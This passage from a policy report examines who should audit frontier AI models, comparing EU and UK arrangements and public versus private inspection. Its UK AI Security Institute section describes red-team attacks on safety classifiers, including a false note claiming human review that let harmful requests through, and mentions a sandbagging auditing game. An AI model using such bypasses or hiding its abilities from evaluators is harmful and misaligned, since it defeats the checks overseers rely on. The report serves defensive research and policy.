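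Both exceptions are sensible, because repeating a full evaluation after a trivial update would waste the time of scarce specialists, and a shortage of evaluators should not block every release. But in both cases the developer makes the first judgment. It decides whether the new model is as safe as the old one, and it sets the terms that evaluators may turn down. A developer that offered two weeks of limited access could find no evaluator willing to accept and then report a shortage. The code also calls for developers to give evaluators adequate access but does not define exactly what that means.

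In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators' skill and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. Strict scoring of financial independence could count against an evaluator that the developer pays, as well as a business partner such as Accenture.

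Another workshop, planned for January 2027, will discuss embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access they should have, on what grounds a developer may redact or delay their reports, and whether a regulator should grade them. Hungary has gone further by proposing to put the EU's own safety teams inside developers, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). A legal right to stay would give these teams security that METR does not have at Anthropic.

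### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department. With an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, it is much larger than METR or Apollo Research and does not need developers' money.

The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It looks for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for ways around a model's safeguards. It had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

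UK AISI discloses more in some reports than in others. In May 2024 it published results for five models but identified them only by colours, so a customer could not tell which developer had the weakest safeguards. Later that year it published reports, written with its American counterpart, on named models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also releases Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for free, and has published guidance, agreed with other institutes, on how outside evaluators can make their results comparable. It has published its own failures too, including the auditors' poor results in its sandbagging game.

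A test of Anthropic's safeguards shows what the British institute can achieve when a developer cooperates. Anthropic protects its Claude chatbot with classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and block help with weapons. It gave early versions of these classifiers to the British institute and its American counterpart to attack. The testers found that a harmful request could get past the classifier if it came with a false note saying a human had already reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic fixed the weakness. The testers also found a more general attack that disguised harmful exchanges. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had restructured its safeguards in response, because patching that attack alone would have left similar ones open.

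This account comes from Anthropic, which had little reason to mention any advice it rejected. Anthropic also wanted what the testers wanted, since a chatbot that helped to make a weapon would be a disaster for the company. The harder case is when acting on the institute's findings would delay a profitable release. The institute cannot order a delay, and no developer is publicly known to have abandoned a release because of its results.

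Access that depends on developers' consent is also unreliable. Leading developers agreed at a summit in Britain in November 2023 that governments should test their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not given the institute this access. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the company's selected partners did.

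The AI Office can now compel developers to give it access to their models, but it has few people who can use that access. The UK AI Security Institute has the staff but must ask developers for access. Auditors in the *AuditBench* experiments did not benefit from deeper access when they lacked the skill to use it, so a legal right to model weights will achieve little without more specialists. Hiring specialists is probably easier than passing a law to give the British institute the Commission's powers, so the EU may have the better starting point.

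### When governments inspect for themselves

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares audits in nine industries, mostly in the United States, to see who does the work. It divides an audit into three steps: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. In nuclear plant cybersecurity, public inspectors and the company's own staff collect the evidence, and a public body judges it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks only the auditors.

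Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves under four conditions:

- A failure could badly harm people outside the company.
- The risks were hard to predict.
- Checking the company's claims took expensive or intrusive tests.
- The evidence was sensitive, for example because it could help an attacker.

Stein and colleagues call the combination of these conditions "criticality". They argue that independence matters more than speed and cost when criticality is high. Private auditors can handle large numbers of similar products more cheaply when it is low; no agency could easily test every new radio device, for example. Public inspection was also more common in industries with only a few large companies, since even a slow-moving agency can manage a small number of audits.

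For AI, they recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, carry out the most sensitive model tests, especially those needing grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors could work under public supervision to check company procedures, performance on standard tests and much of the security. This division need not be permanent. In fields such as aviation and healthcare, agencies learned from years of access to companies' information, wrote clearer standards and then left more of the work to private auditors. This supports starting with direct public inspection of frontier models, because the standards private auditors would need do not exist yet.

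Stein and colleagues also estimated how many people a public body would need by scaling the number of staff who work on audits in each field to the American generative AI industry, which they valued at $25 billion in 2024.

| Field (US) | Public staff on audits | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 |
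| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Radio devices | under 30 | under 30 |

They conclude that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU may need hundreds of auditors. The table's range is so wide that it gives only a rough idea, and they acknowledge that an industry's size does not necessarily determine how many audits it needs. Even so, a few dozen people would be far too few if frontier AI resembles aviation or nuclear power more than it resembles radios.

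The study describes how governments divide the work and does not measure whether the audits are effective. Governments may have chosen public inspection in dangerous industries because it works better, or because voters demanded it after an accident. It assumes that matching the type of auditor to an industry's risks makes audits effective, which is plausible, but nobody has tested this for AI.

### The argument against relying on audits

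The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, argues in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023) that audits should not be at the centre of accountability, whoever carries them out. It objects that technical audits treat harm as a software defect that a developer can repair, when the harm often comes from what the software is for. For example, a face recognition system that works equally well on everyone would do better in an accuracy audit, but it may also make police surveillance more effective.

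AI Now also objects that audits place much of the burden of finding harm on researchers, campaigners and the public, who have far less money and information than the companies. It adds that large technology companies can shape audit standards and sell the tools auditors use, which would strengthen their market position. AI Now would rather have legislatures set firm limits on what companies may do, ban some uses, and make companies show that a product is safe before they sell it.

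The usual reply is that nobody can enforce a rule without checking whether companies obey it. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people in harmful ways or score them unfairly, but a regulator may have to look at a system's data and code to tell whether it does either. Facebook's rule limiting what data apps could request did little for users while no outsider checked compliance. Making companies prove their products are safe also requires an inspector, since somebody has to judge the proof.

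This reply answers only part of AI Now's argument. Some rules need much less inspection than others. A city that bans face recognition by its police only has to find out whether they use it, whereas a city that allows accurate systems has to test each system on different groups of people and repeat the tests after every update. A ban also settles whether the police should have the technology at all, which an auditor has no authority to decide.

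AI Now's approach is weaker for frontier models, because the same model can write software for a hospital or attack its computers. Any workable rule for these risks has to include inspection. If a legislature banned such attacks, inspectors would still have to test whether a new model was capable of them. If it instead limited the size or abilities of models, inspectors would have to measure those.

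### Pressure, pay and capture

A public inspector needs no fee from the developer but depends on politicians. McNeil reports that large European fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, who threatened tariffs in 2025 over EU fines and digital rules. The Commission may hesitate to fine an American AI developer if European carmakers could face tariffs in response. Politicians can also narrow an inspector's remit. When Britain renamed its institute, the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The same announcement included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so the department that tests Anthropic's models also wants to work with the company.

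Pay makes it hard to recruit inspectors. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what frontier developers offer experienced researchers. Public hiring is also slow. The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 but announced the appointment of the office's lead scientific adviser only as enforcement began (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The 60 independent experts on the office's scientific panel had first met only recently.

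Fees on developers could pay for higher salaries, just as compulsory fees fund the American board that inspects accounting firms. Stein and colleagues favour a mix of fees and public money. They also suggest keeping a list of approved outside experts an agency can call on at short notice, which the EU's rules allow the Commission to do.

Regulatory capture may be the hardest of these problems to notice. The US Federal Aviation Administration, one of the most closely involved inspectors in Stein and colleagues' comparison, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that the agency's managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

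The conditions that made this possible also exist in AI. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, and inspectors often come from developers or may later want to work for them. Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, who have led technical work at the British institute, both previously worked at OpenAI. Experience like theirs helps inspectors find faults, so a ban on hiring from developers would probably do more harm than good. Waiting periods before an inspector can join a developer would do less harm.

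The AI Office also relies on developers' ideas about safety. Martino Lena points out that it partly enforces the Act using criteria that developers set themselves, including what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. She proposes a public list of these choices so that outsiders could compare them across companies. The list would also help people judge the office by showing which of the developers' choices it had accepted.
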